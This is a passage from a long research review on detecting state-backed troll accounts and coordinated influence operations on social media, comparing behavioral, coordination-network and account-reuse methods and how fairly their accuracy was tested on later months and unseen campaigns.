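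After ten actions, GAIL flagged 88.8% of the trolls and 8.5% of the ordinary accounts. Half of the accounts in this test were trolls. If only 2% were, about 18% of the flagged accounts would be trolls.

### Whether behavioral policies resist evasion

Schneider and colleagues conclude that behavioral policies are more robust than text to evasion and corrupted data. Their evidence on corrupted data is good. When they replaced 10% of the actions with random ones, the F1 score of the classifier using simple counts fell by one point, to 93.4%. With 40% replaced, it was 90.9%.

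A detector that tolerates many random changes to an account's recorded activity can still fail against a few deliberate ones. Random noise resembles missing or scrambled records, but a troll operator would choose which actions to change. It could, for example, tell staff to answer comments instead of starting new threads, so that each changed action made the account look more like an ordinary user's.

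The cross-validation scores show only that the detector could recognise other members of a known group, because the trolls used for training and testing came from the same operator, the same list and the same years. The researchers would have needed a forward-in-time test to find out whether it would recognise the agency's later accounts.

The trolls also followed quite narrow routines. In one group of 50 accounts, new threads typically made up about 85% of actions. Another 31 accounts mostly commented directly on other people's threads. The remaining 18 were closer to ordinary users in their behavior but started threads far more often. Much of the detector's success depended on two habits that the agency had little reason to change at the time, because nobody was using them to find its accounts.

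The detector missed three accounts on Reddit's list of trolls every time. They mostly replied to other people, and replies made up 77.5% of one account's actions. Their posts contained no clear sign of state influence, so Reddit may have identified them from private data such as IP addresses. They could have been cover accounts that staff used for normal conversation, or ordinary users whom Reddit listed by mistake, as it did in at least four other cases. If they were trolls, the agency already had accounts this detector could not find.

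Schneider and colleagues also simulated hijacked accounts by generating 100-step histories that began with an ordinary user's policy and then switched to a troll's. When the first 10 steps were ordinary, the behavioral method had an F1 of 90.1%, compared with 88.1% for text. When the first 50 were ordinary, the behavioral method lost its advantage, scoring 86.1% compared with 86.6% for text. The behavioral scores varied more from run to run than the text scores.

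Some operators buy hijacked accounts. The method calculates one policy for an account's whole history, so the old owner's habits dilute the new operator's. A detector could instead classify only recent activity or look for the point where the habits changed.

### A change in an account's own behavior

Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, proposed measuring how much an account's behavior differs from one period to the next and comparing those differences with other accounts'. Their method does not require researchers to decide in advance which habits are suspicious.

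The method turns an account's history into two strings of symbols. One string records actions such as tweets, retweets, replies and long pauses, while the other records whether posts contained text, links, hashtags or images. The version that worked best on influence operations splits the strings into sessions of activity wherever the account was inactive for longer than a set time, such as an hour.

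Next, the program compares each session with the following one by compressing them, much as a computer compresses a file to save space:

Distance = (compressed size of both together − smaller compressed size) ÷ larger compressed size

If two sessions compress to 40 and 50 bytes separately and 60 bytes together, the distance is (60 − 40) ÷ 50, or 0.4. Two nearly identical sessions have a distance close to 0, because the second adds little new information. The program sorts the distances into ten bands for actions and ten for content, which gives 20 features. It then labels an account according to the known accounts with the most similar features.

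Ordinary users' habits usually changed moderately. Some bots hardly changed, while others changed abruptly, perhaps because somebody had given them a new purpose. TEN_GOP, a well-known Russian troll account, alternated between periods that looked ordinary and periods of repetitive posting.

Across 32 influence campaigns on Twitter, the method had a mean F1 of 88%. It reached 100% on one Chinese and one Venezuelan campaign but only 71% on a Qatari one. The test was favorable because, for each account classified, the classifier had been trained on all the other selected accounts from the same campaign. The researchers also reported the best result from ten classifier settings. The ordinary users posted much less regularly than the trolls, so the classifier may have learned partly from how much data each account had.

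That test is useful to an investigator who has found part of a campaign and wants to find the rest. It is less useful for finding new campaigns, because accounts changed in similar ways within a campaign but differently across campaigns. So no single amount of change identifies an account as a troll.

An operator could avoid sudden changes by keeping each account's behavior consistent, but that would make it harder to reuse old accounts for a new campaign. Buying a hijacked account would also be riskier, since the new operator would have to imitate the previous owner. Genuine users change their behavior too, for example when they take up a new interest or return after a long absence, so a sudden change justifies a closer look but doesn't prove a takeover.

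The signal works only for accounts that last long enough to change. The researchers included only accounts with at least two measured distances, which means at least three sessions. Doppelganger's disposable accounts might post their links and disappear before the detector had enough sessions to compare.

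## Choosing signals from groups of accounts

An operator can give every troll account a believable history, but the accounts usually still have to promote the same things. Researchers look for this with a coordination network, which links accounts that do the same thing at nearly the same time. They don't need labeled trolls to use this method, so it can find previously unknown operations. It also picks up fans, political parties and people reacting to the news, who have ordinary reasons to act together.

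### Building the network

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, described a general version of the method and tried it on cases that included US elections, the Hong Kong protests and the Syrian civil war. They linked accounts by whatever trace suited the case, such as shared images, sequences of hashtags or retweets. Most versions have four steps:

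1. Choose an action, such as sharing a link, using a hashtag, reposting a post or replying to someone.
2. Choose a time window, such as one minute.
3. Link two accounts if they take the same action on the same item within the window. The more often they do so, the stronger the link. Then remove the weakest links.
4. Run a program that finds dense groups, whose members have more or stronger links to each other than to everyone else.

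Suppose accounts A, B and C repost the same five posts within a minute of one another. D reposts one of the five in the same minute, and E reposts all five the next day. With a one-minute window, A, B and C form a tight group, D has only weak links to it and E has none. With a two-day window, E joins the group, although E may just be a fan who reads the same posts.

The action used to link accounts determines which operations the network can reveal. A network of shared links would miss trolls who gang up on a journalist in the replies. Pote, Elmas and colleagues (2025) found in *Coordinated Reply Attacks in Influence Operations* that such attacks mainly target journalists, news media, officials and politicians. They trained one classifier to recognise posts under attack (AUC 0.88) and another to recognise the attacking accounts (AUC 0.97). These classifiers need labelled examples, but the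 finding about targets also suggests monitoring replies to people whom trolls often attack.

Connections between accounts also need careful weighting, because busy accounts often match by chance and many accounts share popular URLs. Pantè and colleagues therefore gave rarely shared URLs more weight than common ones. Another approach is to remove weak connections, but *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* found, in 49 million tweets from six countries, that the usual filters did not pick out the operators' accounts consistently across campaigns.

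### How long the window should be

In *Setting the clock*, Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026) tested time windows from ten seconds to one day on reposts from 14 operations. Short windows produced the groups with the highest share of trolls, but only when an operation worked quickly. In the operation run from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, and in the one run from Ghana and Nigeria, over 80% of windows contained groups made up mostly of trolls, even when the windows were short. In the Armenian operation and one Venezuelan operation, short windows almost never contained such groups. Longer windows revealed slower operations, but the groups then included more ordinary users who had reposted the same content.

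The precision figures are inflated because the researchers calculated them only for windows in which trolls were the majority of at least one group. Someone without labels would not know which windows those were. The test also covered only reposts, so the best window for links or hashtags may be different.

Strong links between accounts were a poor guide to which groups were trolls. In the Egyptian and Emirati operation, the largest group in most one-minute windows consisted almost entirely of trolls, but any two of its accounts seldom had more than one repost in common within that minute. A detector that required several matching reposts per window would have discarded this group.

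An operation can therefore disappear from a network because its accounts start acting hours apart. The operator may have slowed down to avoid detection, or may have hired part-time staff in several time zones.

### Why group signals can last

Operators can easily rewrite posts and biographies, but many accounts must still use a hashtag within a limited time to make it trend. An operation that gave up this coordination would lose some of its reach.

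The form of coordination can still change. *Amplification to Synthesis* (2026) compares data from 2016 and 2024. In 2016, posts about unrelated subjects often appeared at the same moment, which is typical of automated networks. By 2024 this had almost stopped, but 62.5% of posts coincided with another post in the same narrative, which happened only once in the 2016 data. The two datasets may differ for reasons other than tactics, but if tactics did change, a detector should group posts by subject before it looks for synchronized posting.

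Many operators have not adapted. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) covers 734,173 Chinese-language accounts on X that posted identical or nearly identical text between May 2024 and March 2026. They posted 495 million times, an average of about 670 posts each. As the title indicates, much of this activity was commercial, so the total is not a count of state-linked trolls. The accounts still show that simple text matching can find coordination on a very large scale.

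### Why ordinary people produce the same pattern

Politicians coordinate to promote their party's message, and fans coordinate to post the same hashtag. After an earthquake, thousands of strangers may share the same news report within minutes without coordinating. All three groups can look like a troll operation because the network records only who did what and when.

Trolls and ordinary people can also belong to the same group. *Who's in the Gang?* (Weber and Neumann, 2020) repeats an earlier distinction between campaigns controlled by a central organiser, those that infiltrate an existing movement, and those that grow out of a shared ideology. When trolls infiltrate a movement, a dense group around them may consist mostly of sincere supporters.

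Hameed, Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Motif-Based Exploratory Data Analysis for State-Backed Platform Manipulation on Twitter*, prepared for this problem by adding data about the 2020 NBA All-Star game and a television event to their ordinary conversations. They then counted small patterns of replies around a central account. The median count for one star-shaped pattern was 3,776 in troll networks and 158 in ordinary ones. The highest counts were closer, at about 848,000 in troll networks and 659,000 in ordinary ones, so at least one ordinary conversation was nearly as concentrated as the most extreme troll network.

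### When a group is detectable at all

Most coordination networks depend on a person's judgment of how close in time accounts must act to count as coordinated. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci and colleagues replaced this judgment with a statistical test and asked under what conditions any method could detect a group of trolls.

They begin with a pair of accounts that acted on the same item, such as a link. A program measures how soon one account followed the other. It then redraws the times at random 100 times according to a null model, which is a description of how the accounts would behave if they acted independently. The p-value is roughly the share of random versions in which the accounts acted at least as close together as they really did. The program combines the p-values for all the items that the pair shared and turns the result into a score:

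Score = −ln(p) − 1

Independent pairs score 0 on average. A p-value of 0.5 gives a score of −0.31, and a p-value of 0.01 gives 3.61. A group's signal strength is the average score of all its pairs, with pairs that never acted on the same item counted as 0.

Now imagine a square table with a row and a column for each of n accounts, and each pair's score in the cell where they meet. A group of k trolls forms a block of raised scores, but some blocks of independent accounts will have high scores by luck. If a program could check every possible group of k accounts, it would detect the trolls once their signal strength exceeded roughly:

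Threshold = 2 × √(ln(n ÷ k) ÷ (k − 1))

Among 10,000 accounts, the threshold is about 0.43 for a group of 100 and 1.75 for a group of 10. The smaller group needs a signal four times as strong because it has only 45 pairs over which a slight excess can add up, compared with 4,950 in the larger group. In the theory's model of coordination, a signal of 0.43 means that the median pair has a p-value of 0.37 instead of 0.5, a difference too small to notice in a single pair.

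The 16 accounts that Twitter linked to Russian activity in the Central African Republic would need a signal of about 1.31 in a population of this size. The formula is accurate only for large groups, so the figures for 10 and 16 accounts are rough.

A real program can't check every group, because the number of ways to choose 100 accounts from 10,000 has 242 digits. Iannucci and colleagues therefore distinguish three regimes. For 100 trolls among 10,000 accounts they are:

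- **Impossible**, below about 0.31. No test is reliable, however much computing power it uses. The probability of a false alarm and the probability of a miss add up to at least 34%.
- **Hard**, from 0.31 to about 1.01. An exhaustive search would work from 0.43 upward, but neither of the fast tests that the researchers analysed does. Between 0.31 and 0.43, it is unknown whether any test works.
- **Easy**, above 1.01. A fast test can detect that a group exists, although identifying its members may be harder.

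For 10 trolls, the easy regime begins only at about 11. Searching a larger population also raises both thresholds. With 100 trolls among a million accounts, the exhaustive threshold rises only to 0.61, but the easy regime begins at about 10 instead of 1. Narrowing the search first, for example to accounts that discuss one election, should therefore help.

Combining several kinds of action can lower every threshold. If the same trolls coordinate equally strongly in four independent ways, adding the four scores makes the signal four times as large but only doubles the random variation. This halves the thresholds, from 0.43 to about 0.22 for 100 accounts and from 1.75 to about 0.88 for 10.

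### What happened on 26 real operations

Iannucci and colleagues applied the theory to the 26 operations in the dataset by Seckin and colleagues. They examined seven kinds of action: using a hashtag, sharing a link, mentioning an account, replying to a post or to an account, and reposting a post or an account. They tried four null models, which differ in how much similar timing is expected by chance. In the table, a case is one operation analyzed using either one kind of action or all seven combined.

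| Null model | How it redraws the times | Cases rated easy | Median F1 in easy cases |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Uniform for the action | Evenly over the whole period in which anyone took that kind of action | 84% | 0.45 |
| Uniform for the account | Evenly over the account's own active period | 81% | 0.48 |
| Account activity | On the same date, at hours when the account is usually active | 54% | 0.46 |
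| Item virality | From the times when all accounts acted on the same item | 36% | 0.39 |

The result depended heavily on the null model. When each kind of action was analyzed separately, all four null models agreed on the regime in only 22% of cases.

None of the four models is clearly the right choice. The two uniform models count daily routines and shared reactions to news as coordination, so ordinary accounts score above zero. The item-virality model allows for shared reactions, but it found no signal in half the cases, partly because the dataset contains only a sample of ordinary users. Many of the posts and links had activity from only two accounts, with no others to compare them with.

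Among the best results, one version reached a median F1 of 0.62 for reposts of the same post, compared with 0.39 for the best of 20 earlier methods. But the researchers had given the program the number of trolls to look for, which a real investigator would not know. Even in the easy cases, the program typically found only 34% to 38% of an operation's accounts.

The simplest null models identified the trolls best, but this may be due more to the data than to the models. The platform may have caught mainly operations that made little effort to disguise their timing. Control accounts also have much shorter histories in the dataset, which affects how unusual a coincidence looks. The results are therefore weak evidence that the method would find an operation that hides its timing well.

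Combining actions helped less than the theory predicts. A typical pair of accounts had acted on the same items through only 1.34 of the seven kinds of action, and different trolls in the same operation specialised in different actions. Every operation that was easy to detect by combining actions was already easy to detect from a single kind of action.

### Why a dense group may not be an operation

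Programs that search for dense groups will find some in almost any data, including random data. A common safeguard is to shuffle the link strengths many times and check whether the real group is denser than those in the shuffled networks. Iannucci and colleagues found that this safeguard does not work well. The account-activity model rated 51 cases as impossible. In 46 of them the data still passed the shuffling test for a significant pattern, but the program found more trolls than expected by chance in only 18.

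Combining all seven actions made the problem worse. The group that the program returned had a median precision of 4% to 22%, depending on the null model, so most of its members were control accounts. These accounts also acted more closely together than the trolls did, with a signal 1.5 to 3.8 times as strong.

An investigator who ranked groups by density would therefore often start with the wrong people. A dense group justifies a closer look at what its members post and who they are. The investigator needs other evidence, such as shared login records or false identities, before calling it an influence operation.

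### Methods that combine time and several actions

A detector that tracks several actions should be less likely to lose an operation that changes its methods, as the Saudi one did in 2018. Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior*, compared ways to combine several actions on two Twitter datasets. Merging all actions into one network hid many groups. Keeping a separate layer for each action and searching the layers together preserved nearly all the groups that single actions revealed, and added others. But a detector that requires accounts to coordinate in every layer finds only the most tightly organised groups.

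This is compatible with the disappointing results on the 26 operations. Iannucci and colleagues added up the evidence from the actions, which weakens a strong signal in one action if the others provide little evidence. More groups also do not necessarily mean more trolls.

Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, kept the layers separate and replaced the fixed window with a gradual decline. Each time two accounts act on the same item, their link in that layer grows by:

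e^(−β × time between the actions) ÷ (number of accounts that acted on the item − 1)

The value of β sets how quickly a coincidence loses importance as the time between the two actions grows, and it can differ between layers. Suppose β is 0.1 per minute and two accounts share a link five minutes apart. If only one other account shared it, the connection between them grows by 0.30. If 1,001 accounts shared it, the connection grows by 0.0006. Giving less weight to widely shared links reduces the effect of breaking news, although a small group of fans could still score highly.

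The time-aware method worked well despite irregular timing in simulations, including one in which six coordinated accounts took turns being active. With one layer, it split these accounts into two groups and scored an F1 of 0.67. With a second layer that contained a more regular pattern, it scored 1.00. The simulation was easy in one respect, because the 40 ordinary users acted at random times and had no shared news or routines.

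On the 26 real operations, the method ranked first of 20 on a measure that rewards large groups made up mostly of trolls. Its best group in each operation usually consisted mostly of trolls but missed part of the operation, so an investigator would have to combine several groups to reconstruct it. The researchers also argue that separate layers protect against trolls that hide their coordination among many irrelevant likes or follows. This is plausible, but none of the three simulations tested it.

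Another approach is to learn what a troll network looks like from labeled operations, as Vargas and colleagues did with daily coordination networks. *IOHunter* (Minici, Luceri and colleagues, 2025) combined a language model with a neural network that learns from links between accounts. It outperformed earlier methods on operations from six countries, including when it had few labeled examples. *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2025) uses no labels, which is more useful when an operation resembles nothing in the archives.

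### Methods that look for reused accounts

Believable accounts take work to create, so an operator has a reason to use them more than once. Tardelli, Nizzoli and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal dynamics of coordinated online behavior*, tracked how groups of coordinated accounts changed over time instead of merging all their activity into one network. An investigator can use this kind of analysis to see which accounts remain when a group moves to a new subject.

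Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, used Amazon product reviews to develop a method that does not require the accounts to act together. For each product, the program compares recent ratings with the product's usual ratings, without seeing who wrote them, and subtracts the difference that chance alone would produce. Once this result is fixed, the program adds it to the score of every account that took part. An account's score rises little if it reviews one manipulated product, but becomes high if it repeatedly reviews products with distorted ratings.

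The researchers planted fake five-star ratings in real Amazon data and varied how often they reused each fake account. The AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing, when each account appeared once, and 0.80 when each appeared 16 times. Part of this rise may reflect how active the accounts were. To control for this, the researchers matched fake accounts that each appeared eight times with equally active counterparts, and the AUC was 0.74.

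The reuse score did less well in a more realistic search, with the planted accounts mixed in among about 1.68 million real ones. An investigator using it would have had to check 5,144 accounts to find half the planted ones. Ranking accounts by their number of reviews required only 907 checks, because few real customers had written as many as eight. The reuse score was more useful for comparing equally active accounts, where the typical planted account ranked above about 93% of the real ones.

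The method also worked well when combined with a coordination network. One test mixed two simulated attacks, one visible only in the ratings and the other only in which accounts appeared together. The reuse score alone had an AUC of 0.62, the network measure alone had 0.75, and the two combined had 0.87.

Reuse does not help against disposable accounts such as Doppelganger's, because they disappear before they can build up a score. The method also failed in a simulation where the campaign never stopped, since ordinary users then encountered the distortion as often as the fake accounts did. Guo and colleagues did not test the method on trolls. A social network would need an equivalent of the usual ratings, such as the normal mix of opinions in replies to a newspaper, but that mix can change overnight when news breaks.

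The table compares how the main methods should respond to changes in an operation. Its entries are partly inferences from how each method works, because none of these tests involved an operator reacting to the detector.

| Method | Changes it should withstand | Changes that weaken it | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action in a short window | New names, photographs and biographies | Slower posting; a switch to another action | Reposts from 14 operations |
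| Time-aware method with separate layers | A switch between the actions it covers; irregular delays; accounts that take turns | Accounts that no longer act on the same items | 26 operations; turn-taking only in simulation |
| Pair scores against a null model | Reworded posts; changes in each account's usual hours, with a suitable null model | Smaller groups; timing that matches the crowd's | 26 operations |
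| Account reuse | Accounts that avoid acting together; new combinations of accounts each time | Disposable accounts; single attacks; constant activity | Simulated attacks on Amazon ratings |

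## Testing on later months and on unseen campaigns

A detector usually scores best on accounts from the campaigns it was trained on. But its users need to know how well it will work next month, or against an operation that nobody has found yet. Several published detectors with F1 scores near 0.9 did little better than chance when researchers tested them on another state's trolls.

### Why a random split flatters a detector

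In a random split, the researcher shuffles all the labeled accounts, trains the classifier on most of them and tests it on the rest. Ten-fold cross-validation repeats this with ten different test sets. The test accounts are new to the classifier, but it has trained on other accounts from the same campaigns. Accounts from one campaign often share staff, slogans, links and creation dates, so a classifier can do well just by learning details specific to that campaign.

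*Cross-National Information Attacks*, a recent study of South Korean news comments, tested four classifiers that used 24 features to separate 70 known trolls from 81 other users. Their F1 scores were between 0.91 and 0.94 in ten-fold cross-validation. The most influential feature in the best classifier was how often a user followed known trolls. This feature helps find the remaining members of a network that investigators have partly uncovered, but it would not be available for a new operation, which has no known trolls to follow.

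A random split can also make a very small dataset look sufficient. Saeed and colleagues tested their classifier on 33 Venezuelan trolls and 500 ordinary users and reported 99.6% precision, recall and F1. Missing one troll would lower recall on the trolls to 97%, so the 99.6% is probably an average over both groups, dominated by the ordinary users. Even perfect recall on the trolls would mainly show that the 33 accounts resembled each other.

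Information also leaks across time. If a classifier is trained on posts from June and August and tested on posts from July, its training data includes hashtags that the campaign was about to adopt. If it classifies single posts, one account's posts can also end up in both the training and test data, and the classifier may then succeed by recognising the account.

Researchers can reduce the problem by removing the clues that are most specific to the training campaign. *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* does this with the websites that accounts link to. For each website, it calculates:

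γ = share of the trolls' links that go to the website ÷ share of ordinary users' links that go to it

If a website receives 2% of the trolls' links and 0.1% of ordinary users' links, γ is 20. The program removes every website with a γ above a chosen limit, so the classifier can't rely on the addresses of one operation's fake news sites. It has to use websites that many people share, which another operation might use too. A strict limit will probably lower the misleading score from a random split, because it removes the strongest clues.

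### How to run the two tests

A forward-in-time test imitates using the detector on a particular date:

1. Pick a date, and train only on what trolls and ordinary users did before it.
2. Choose the features, settings and cutoff using the earlier data alone.
3. If a feature covers several days, leave a gap, so that no day counts in both training and testing.
4. Test on later activity by both trolls and ordinary users.
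5. Move the date forward and repeat. Report the scores by how far ahead the detector had to look.

The result of testing a detector on later months depends on whether the same accounts also appear in the training data. If they do, the test mostly measures how well the detector can keep identifying those accounts. To find out whether it would detect their replacements, researchers have to test it on accounts that are not in the training data.

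An unseen-campaign test works differently:

1. Group the campaigns by operator, as far as anyone knows who ran them.
2. Set aside all of one operator's campaigns, along with the ordinary users collected for comparison with them.
3. Train on everything else, and choose the cutoff without looking at the missing operator.
4. Test on the missing operator, then repeat the process for each of the others.
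5. Report every operator's result, because a good average can hide one that the detector almost completely misses.

Grouping campaigns by operator can be difficult. In March 2020 Twitter released about 40,000 posts by accounts in Ghana and Nigeria. Vargas and colleagues list what appears to be this archive as a Russian campaign. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) treats it as a separate actor with no campaigns in the training data. Both choices are defensible, since the staff were West African but Facebook had linked the operation to people associated with the Internet Research Agency. However, Tian and Rizoiu's training data included the agency's own accounts, so a good score on this archive doesn't prove that a detector can detect accounts run by a new operator.

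### Following a campaign from month to month

In *Content-Based Features Predict Social Media Influence Operations* (2020), Alizadeh and colleagues ran one of the largest sets of forward-in-time tests. The data included 7.2 million posts from about 8,000 Chinese, Russian and Venezuelan troll accounts, according to Princeton School of Public and International Affairs' *Tracking Misinformation Campaigns in Real-Time Is Possible, Study Shows* (2020). The researchers classified each post together with a link in it. Some features described the post itself, such as its length. Others compared it with what people were sharing at the time, such as whether the link led to one of the 25 political websites that trolls shared most.

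The researchers trained new classifiers every month and gave them five tasks:

1. Find posts by other trolls from the same campaign in the same month.
2. Find the campaign's posts in the following month.
3. Find posts in the following month by troll accounts that were new.
4. Find trolls from a different Twitter data release.
5. Find trolls on a different platform, for example on Reddit after training on Twitter.

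The same-month task is close to a random split, and the two next-month tasks test on data from after the training period. None of the tasks tested a classifier on a campaign by a new operator, because each classifier's training and test trolls came from the same country.

Across 463 tests, the method nearly always distinguished trolls' posts from ordinary ones, with F1 scores from 0.74 to 0.99 depending on the campaign and the task. Venezuelan trolls were the easiest to detect and Russian trolls the hardest. Slashdot's *AI System Detects Posts By Foreign 'Trolls' On Facebook and Twitter* quotes one researcher as putting accuracy at close to 99% for the Venezuelan campaigns, 90% or 91% for the Chinese one and around 85% for the Russian one. The Venezuelan trolls only retweeted certain people and topics, something few genuine users do.

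The habits that gave the Russian trolls away kept changing. In early 2016, they often linked to far-right websites in posts where such links didn't fit. In early 2017, they stood out by the odd way they linked to political websites. A classifier trained on the first habit and never updated would have relied on the wrong signal a year later, so the researchers retrained theirs every month.

Monthly retraining requires labels for the previous month's trolls. Outside researchers couldn't have had these in 2016, because Twitter didn't publish its first archive until October 2018. Alizadeh told Inverse, in *how to tell a bot from a human*, that the month-by-month design simulated having the system in 2016. A platform could come closer to those conditions if it confirmed trolls within weeks. For everyone else, the scores are an upper limit on what the method could have achieved at the time.

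Accuracy also fell as the time between the training and test data grew. In Tian and Rizoiu's newer results, a detector trained on data from 2018 and 2019 had an F1 of 0.69 on early 2020 and 0.55 on 2021. When they added 2020 to the training data, the score for 2021 rose to 0.74. Some of that improvement may have come from having more data of any age, but a detector's old score is clearly unreliable after a year without new training examples.

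### Did exposure make Russian trolls harder to find?

Russian trolls became harder to detect over the period that Alizadeh and colleagues studied. According to the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs, investigators may have exposed the trolls' posts and forced them to change tactics. The school also reports that the Russians seem to have produced less in 2018 than in earlier years.

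Lower output could explain much of the decline, even if the trolls' tactics didn't change. DFRLab counted far fewer posts in the agency's second wave, so a classifier trained on one month's posts had far fewer troll posts to learn from. Precision also falls when troll posts are rarer.

*Five Myths About Influence Operations* (2026) also provides evidence against a quick reaction by operators. It examines 25 million tweets from seven state campaigns and finds that operators mostly followed scripts. Apparent responses to feedback were rare and soon faded. But operators who ignore how many likes their posts get could still react to losing hundreds of accounts, so this finding doesn't rule out a response to removals.

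Researchers could test the volume explanation by randomly discarding posts from 2016 and 2017 until each month had as few as a typical month in 2018, then retraining the classifiers. If accuracy fell to the 2018 level, lower volume could explain the decline without any change in the trolls' behavior. The drop in output is documented, but without such a test, the idea that the trolls were forced to change tactics remains a reasonable guess. Both may have contributed, since the second wave's personas and borrowed headlines differed from what came before.

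### When the campaign is new

Vargas and colleagues tested the same detector on later activity and on unseen campaigns, so the two results can be compared directly. The detector analyzed the activity of a whole community, such as a troll campaign or the members of Congress, over a day or a week. For each of six kinds of coordination, it built a network and measured seven properties, including the number of accounts and the size of the largest connected group. A random forest then classified the activity from these 42 numbers.

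The researchers trained the forest on the previous 60 days of activity, tested it on new activity, then moved forward a day and repeated the process until the end of 2019. To keep the test fair, they chose the 60-day window using data from the first three months of 2018, which they left out of the results. They also left a gap between training and testing so that no week of activity overlapped both.

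In the easier test, the new activity came from the campaigns and communities in the training data. In the harder one, it came from a campaign and a community that the forest had never seen. These are the results for weekly activity:

| Source of the new activity | Troll campaigns in training | Trolls' share of test cases | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Known campaigns | 5 | 1 in 4 | 98.5% | 98.2% | 0.98 |
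| Known campaigns | 2 | 1 in 10 | 98.0% | 97.1% | 0.97 |
| Unseen campaign | 5 | 1 in 3 | 60.2% | 87.7% | 0.71 |
| Unseen campaign | 2 | 1 in 9 | 28.3% | 71.5% | 0.40 |

The score of 0.98 is for an unusually easy forecast, because the detector had to predict only about a week ahead and had correct labels for everything up to that point. A platform that knew this much about a campaign would probably have removed it already.

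Most of the drop to an F1 of 0.40 comes from the design of the test rather than from having too few campaigns to learn from. The researchers made trolls much rarer in the tests with two training campaigns, which lowers precision by itself. The published averages imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 23% of ordinary activity when trained on two campaigns and about 29% when trained on five. If trolls had made up a third of the cases in both tests, precision would have been about 61% with two campaigns and 60% with five, and F1 about 0.66 and 0.71. These estimates are rough because the published figures average many runs. They suggest that extra campaigns mainly helped the detector miss fewer trolls and did little to prevent false alarms.

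Political events clearly caused some of the false alarms. On February 5, 2019, President Trump gave the State of the Union address, and so many members of Congress posted about it that the detector misclassified them as a troll campaign, even in the test with familiar communities. In the harder test, three of the ten days with the most frequent errors coincided with political events: the State of the Union address, Trump's declaration of a national emergency later that month, and Remembrance Sunday, when British politicians honor the war dead.

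They could not find a cause for the other seven days, which had fairly little coordination, but of several kinds at once. Most of the errors in any one run also fell on days that the detector did not repeatedly get wrong. Switching the detector off during big political events would therefore have prevented only a small share of the false alarms.

The detector seems to have learned a crude rule that large retweet networks indicate an ordinary community and most other dense coordination indicates trolls. When the researchers plotted the activity, each troll campaign formed its own cluster with little overlap, so the campaigns may not have shared much of a pattern for the detector to learn.

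### Why one detector kept working and others did not

Saeed and colleagues report a far better result on unseen campaigns. They trained their 45-feature classifier on each of 19 campaigns in turn and tested it on the others. It did best when trained on the Internet Research Agency's accounts, detecting 24,247 of 25,667 trolls from other campaigns (94%). It did poorly when trained on the smallest campaigns, one of which had only three or four accounts.

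Tian and Rizoiu found nearly the opposite. Detectors that used the text of posts, the way posts spread or both had average macro-F1 scores between 0.84 and 0.92 when they trained and tested on the same state actor. When they were tested on a different actor from the one they trained on, the averages fell to between 0.52 and 0.55. Random guessing would score about 0.5, because half of the accounts in each test were trolls.

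The studies' different measures explain very little of the gap. The 94% is recall alone, and a detector that flagged everybody would have a recall of 100%. However, Saeed and colleagues also ran the classifier on 629 random Twitter users, and it flagged only 11 (1.7%). With those error rates and equal numbers of trolls and ordinary users, its macro-F1 would be about 0.96.

The choice of ordinary users for comparison probably explains much more. Saeed and colleagues drew theirs from a random sample of all tweets, so many would have had no interest in politics. Tian and Rizoiu compared each campaign with users who discussed similar topics and posted about as much. These users are much harder to distinguish from trolls, because trolls imitate people like them. Feehan (2026), in *Framing Influence*, found that the language features most strongly associated with the Internet Research Agency overlap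 substantially with legitimate American political speech.

As a hypothetical example, suppose Saeed and colleagues' classifier still caught 94% of trolls but wrongly flagged 75% of the people who discussed the same topics. Its recall would be unchanged, but its macro-F1 would be about 0.54.

The way the researchers collected the data may also have helped. The trolls in every campaign came from Twitter's archive, while the ordinary users came from its search service. If the two sources recorded mentions differently, a classifier could partly detect which source an account's data came from, and that clue would work equally well on every campaign.

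Features are a less convincing explanation on their own. Saeed and colleagues relied mostly on account details and habits, which might be expected to carry over to new campaigns better than text. But Tian and Rizoiu also tested a random forest that used account features, and it did worse than the text detector. The table gives macro-F1 for each detector in four situations:

| Detector | Same campaigns | Known operator, later period | Unseen operator | Unseen operator, later period |
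|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Account features | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Text | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| How posts spread | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Text, designed to adapt from a few examples | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Coordination network | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| IOHunter (coordination network and text) | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

The six detectors score within nine points of each other on familiar campaigns, but the gap between best and worst grows to 35 points on an unseen operator. A buyer who compared them by their scores on familiar campaigns would have had little reason to prefer the ones that still performed well on the unseen operator.

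A detector can score below 0.5 even when its features are useful. In this test, a detector that flagged nobody would score 0.33, even if it had ranked every troll above every ordinary user. Part of the sharp drop may therefore come from a cutoff that suited the old campaigns but not the new one. Reporting AUC too would show how well the detector ranks users regardless of the cutoff.

The detectors that used coordination networks lost the least performance. This fits *Five Myths About Influence Operations*, which finds that the language of individual troll accounts has drifted from the patterns of 2016, while trolls still coordinate 7 to 70 times more tightly than matched real users. But Tian and Rizoiu's test also favored these detectors, because trolls made up half the accounts, and a troll group is much easier to see in such a sample than among millions of ordinary users.

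Overlap in time explains another part of the difference. Several of the campaigns that Saeed and colleagues used had been active in the same years and had used the same imitation apps, which the classifier used as a feature. Tian and Rizoiu held out campaigns that Twitter disclosed later than those in the training data. The six detectors each lost another seven to nine points when they were tested on an unseen operator's later period. For most of them, this drop was much smaller than the one caused by the change of operator.

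Saeed and colleagues' 94% is good evidence that their classifier can tell state trolls from random Twitter users, but weak evidence that it can tell them from people who argue about politics. The obvious way to find out is to run it on ordinary users matched to the trolls by topic, which nobody has done yet.

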